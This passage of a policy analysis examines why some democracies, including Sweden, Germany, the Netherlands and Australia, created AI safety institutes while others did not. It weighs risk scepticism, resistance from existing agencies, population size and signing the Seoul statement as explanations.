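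This still does not show that ministers compared the institute with the AI factory and preferred the factory. The slides cover only what the ministers funded, and an institute costing SEK 30 million could have been dropped at any stage, perhaps because no ministry was pressing for it.

### Doubts about catastrophic risk

The clearest official doubt about the risk came from the Dutch intelligence services, which judged in December 2024 that AI capable of taking control from people was very unlikely to affect national security. That may have made an institute seem less urgent, but the cabinet was studying one by June 2026, before the summer's incidents.

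Doubt does not always count against an institute. Sweden's AI Commission was sceptical of extreme risks and wanted an institute partly for that reason.

According to hey.paris, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the renamed US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he attacked regulation justified by national security and gave the body the task of guarding against burdensome foreign rules. The Trump administration plainly had little patience for the idea of AI safety, but it kept a body that tests models.

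Concern about extreme risks did not guarantee an institute either. The German government's reliance on the International AI Safety Report in 2025 suggests that it took the dangers seriously, but it had no plan to create an institute.

There is little survey evidence, and most of it is about other questions. McGavin and colleagues cited figures showing that most New Zealanders wanted AI regulation, but a person can want it because of deepfakes or job losses and have no opinion on pandemics. Such figures also don't show what ministers believed.

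National strategies that leave out catastrophic risk are also weak evidence that governments doubt it. The Italian cabinet wrote about human dignity and Spanish ministers wrote about rights, but neither claimed that AI was unlikely to help someone build a biological weapon. They may have believed that, assumed the EU was handling the risk, or never been briefed on it. Politicians also choose topics to suit their audience.

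### Existing agencies

Sweden is the only state in the table with documented resistance from existing bodies, but it is also the only one where a finished proposal for an institute went out to agencies for comment and the replies became public. Officials elsewhere may have objected in meetings, so the empty cells in that column could result as much from a lack of public records as from a lack of resistance.

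FOI, the defence research agency, had a narrower objection than it first appears. It wanted seven existing bodies, including itself, the signals intelligence agency and the police, to have central roles in work on AI in safety-critical activities. With FOI coordinating, this would have resembled France's INESIA. RISE also wanted researchers and the security agencies to share a permanent capacity to track AI threats. Both bodies asked for some of the work, so they must have seen some value in it.

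Outside the agencies, the graduate union Akavia backed the commission's plan for an independent authority. It asked for the institute to work with unions and professional associations, which would have given Akavia a role too.

Germany's experience suggests how a government can avoid this kind of resistance. Two agencies supply the institute's staff, and neither is known to have opposed it. But moving the evaluators out of those agencies could become harder once the agencies regard the work as theirs.

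A preference for existing institutions is also too common to explain much, on its own, about why some countries lack an institute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the twenty jurisdictions it covers mostly rely on bodies they already had, yet eleven of them, counting the EU with its AI Office, have an institute or something equivalent. Governments that rely on existing agencies for enforcement evidently often add a new body for testing, and none of the institutes in the study has enforcement powers.

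According to the same study, the others should not be treated as laggards, since middle powers' focus on how people use AI may reflect a different choice about what to govern. This explanation fits Spain, where the government founded a supervisor early and gave it a coherent set of duties. It fits the Netherlands less well, because Jetten himself said the country should have an institute.

### Too few cases to separate the causes

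Research on AI safety institutes has mostly described the ones that exist. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) counted seven jurisdictions with an institute and set out the institutes' characteristics, functions and challenges. It called them one of the first models of AI governance that several governments had adopted in similar form. Studying only the governments that founded institutes can show what they have in common, but telling whether those features led them to do so requires comparing them with governments that did not.

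The 22 democracies compared above allow a rough check of these explanations. All eight with an institute have more than 25 million people. Of the fourteen without one, eleven have fewer, and the three larger ones (Italy, Poland and Spain) belong to the EU. So every state without an institute is small or in the EU, and often both.

This pattern would make sense if the fixed cost of a useful team deterred small states, and larger ones thought Brussels was already responsible. But the cutoff of 25 million people fits well partly because it was chosen to fit. Singapore, which this count of democracies excludes, has six million people and an institute.

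Signing the Seoul statement is an even better predictor. All ten state signatories except Italy had founded an institute by December 2026, if France and Germany count. None of the other thirteen states in the first section's table had signed. Signing probably had some effect, since campaigners in Germany could remind ministers of it. But the states invited to Seoul were mostly large economies or already interested in AI safety, and might have founded institutes anyway.

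Size, wealth, alliances, the Seoul signature and an early interest in AI overlap so much that 22 cases can't separate their effects. The two states that changed course are more informative, because most of those factors stayed the same in each. Germany changed course two months after the announcement of Mythos. Australia did so five months before it, while its government was giving up a general AI law. The Swedish, Italian and Spanish governments saw the same news about Mythos in April 2026 and, as far as is publicly known, planned no institute. Sweden already had a proposal ready, so such a shock may only matter where there is both a prepared proposal and a minister willing to take it up.

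Better evidence would have to come from inside the ministries. In Australia's released briefs, officials advise ministers on what the institute would do and how soon it could start. Sweden is a promising place to look for similar documents because of its tradition of public access to official records, especially for any record of the finance ministry's advice after it read the replies from RISE and FOI.
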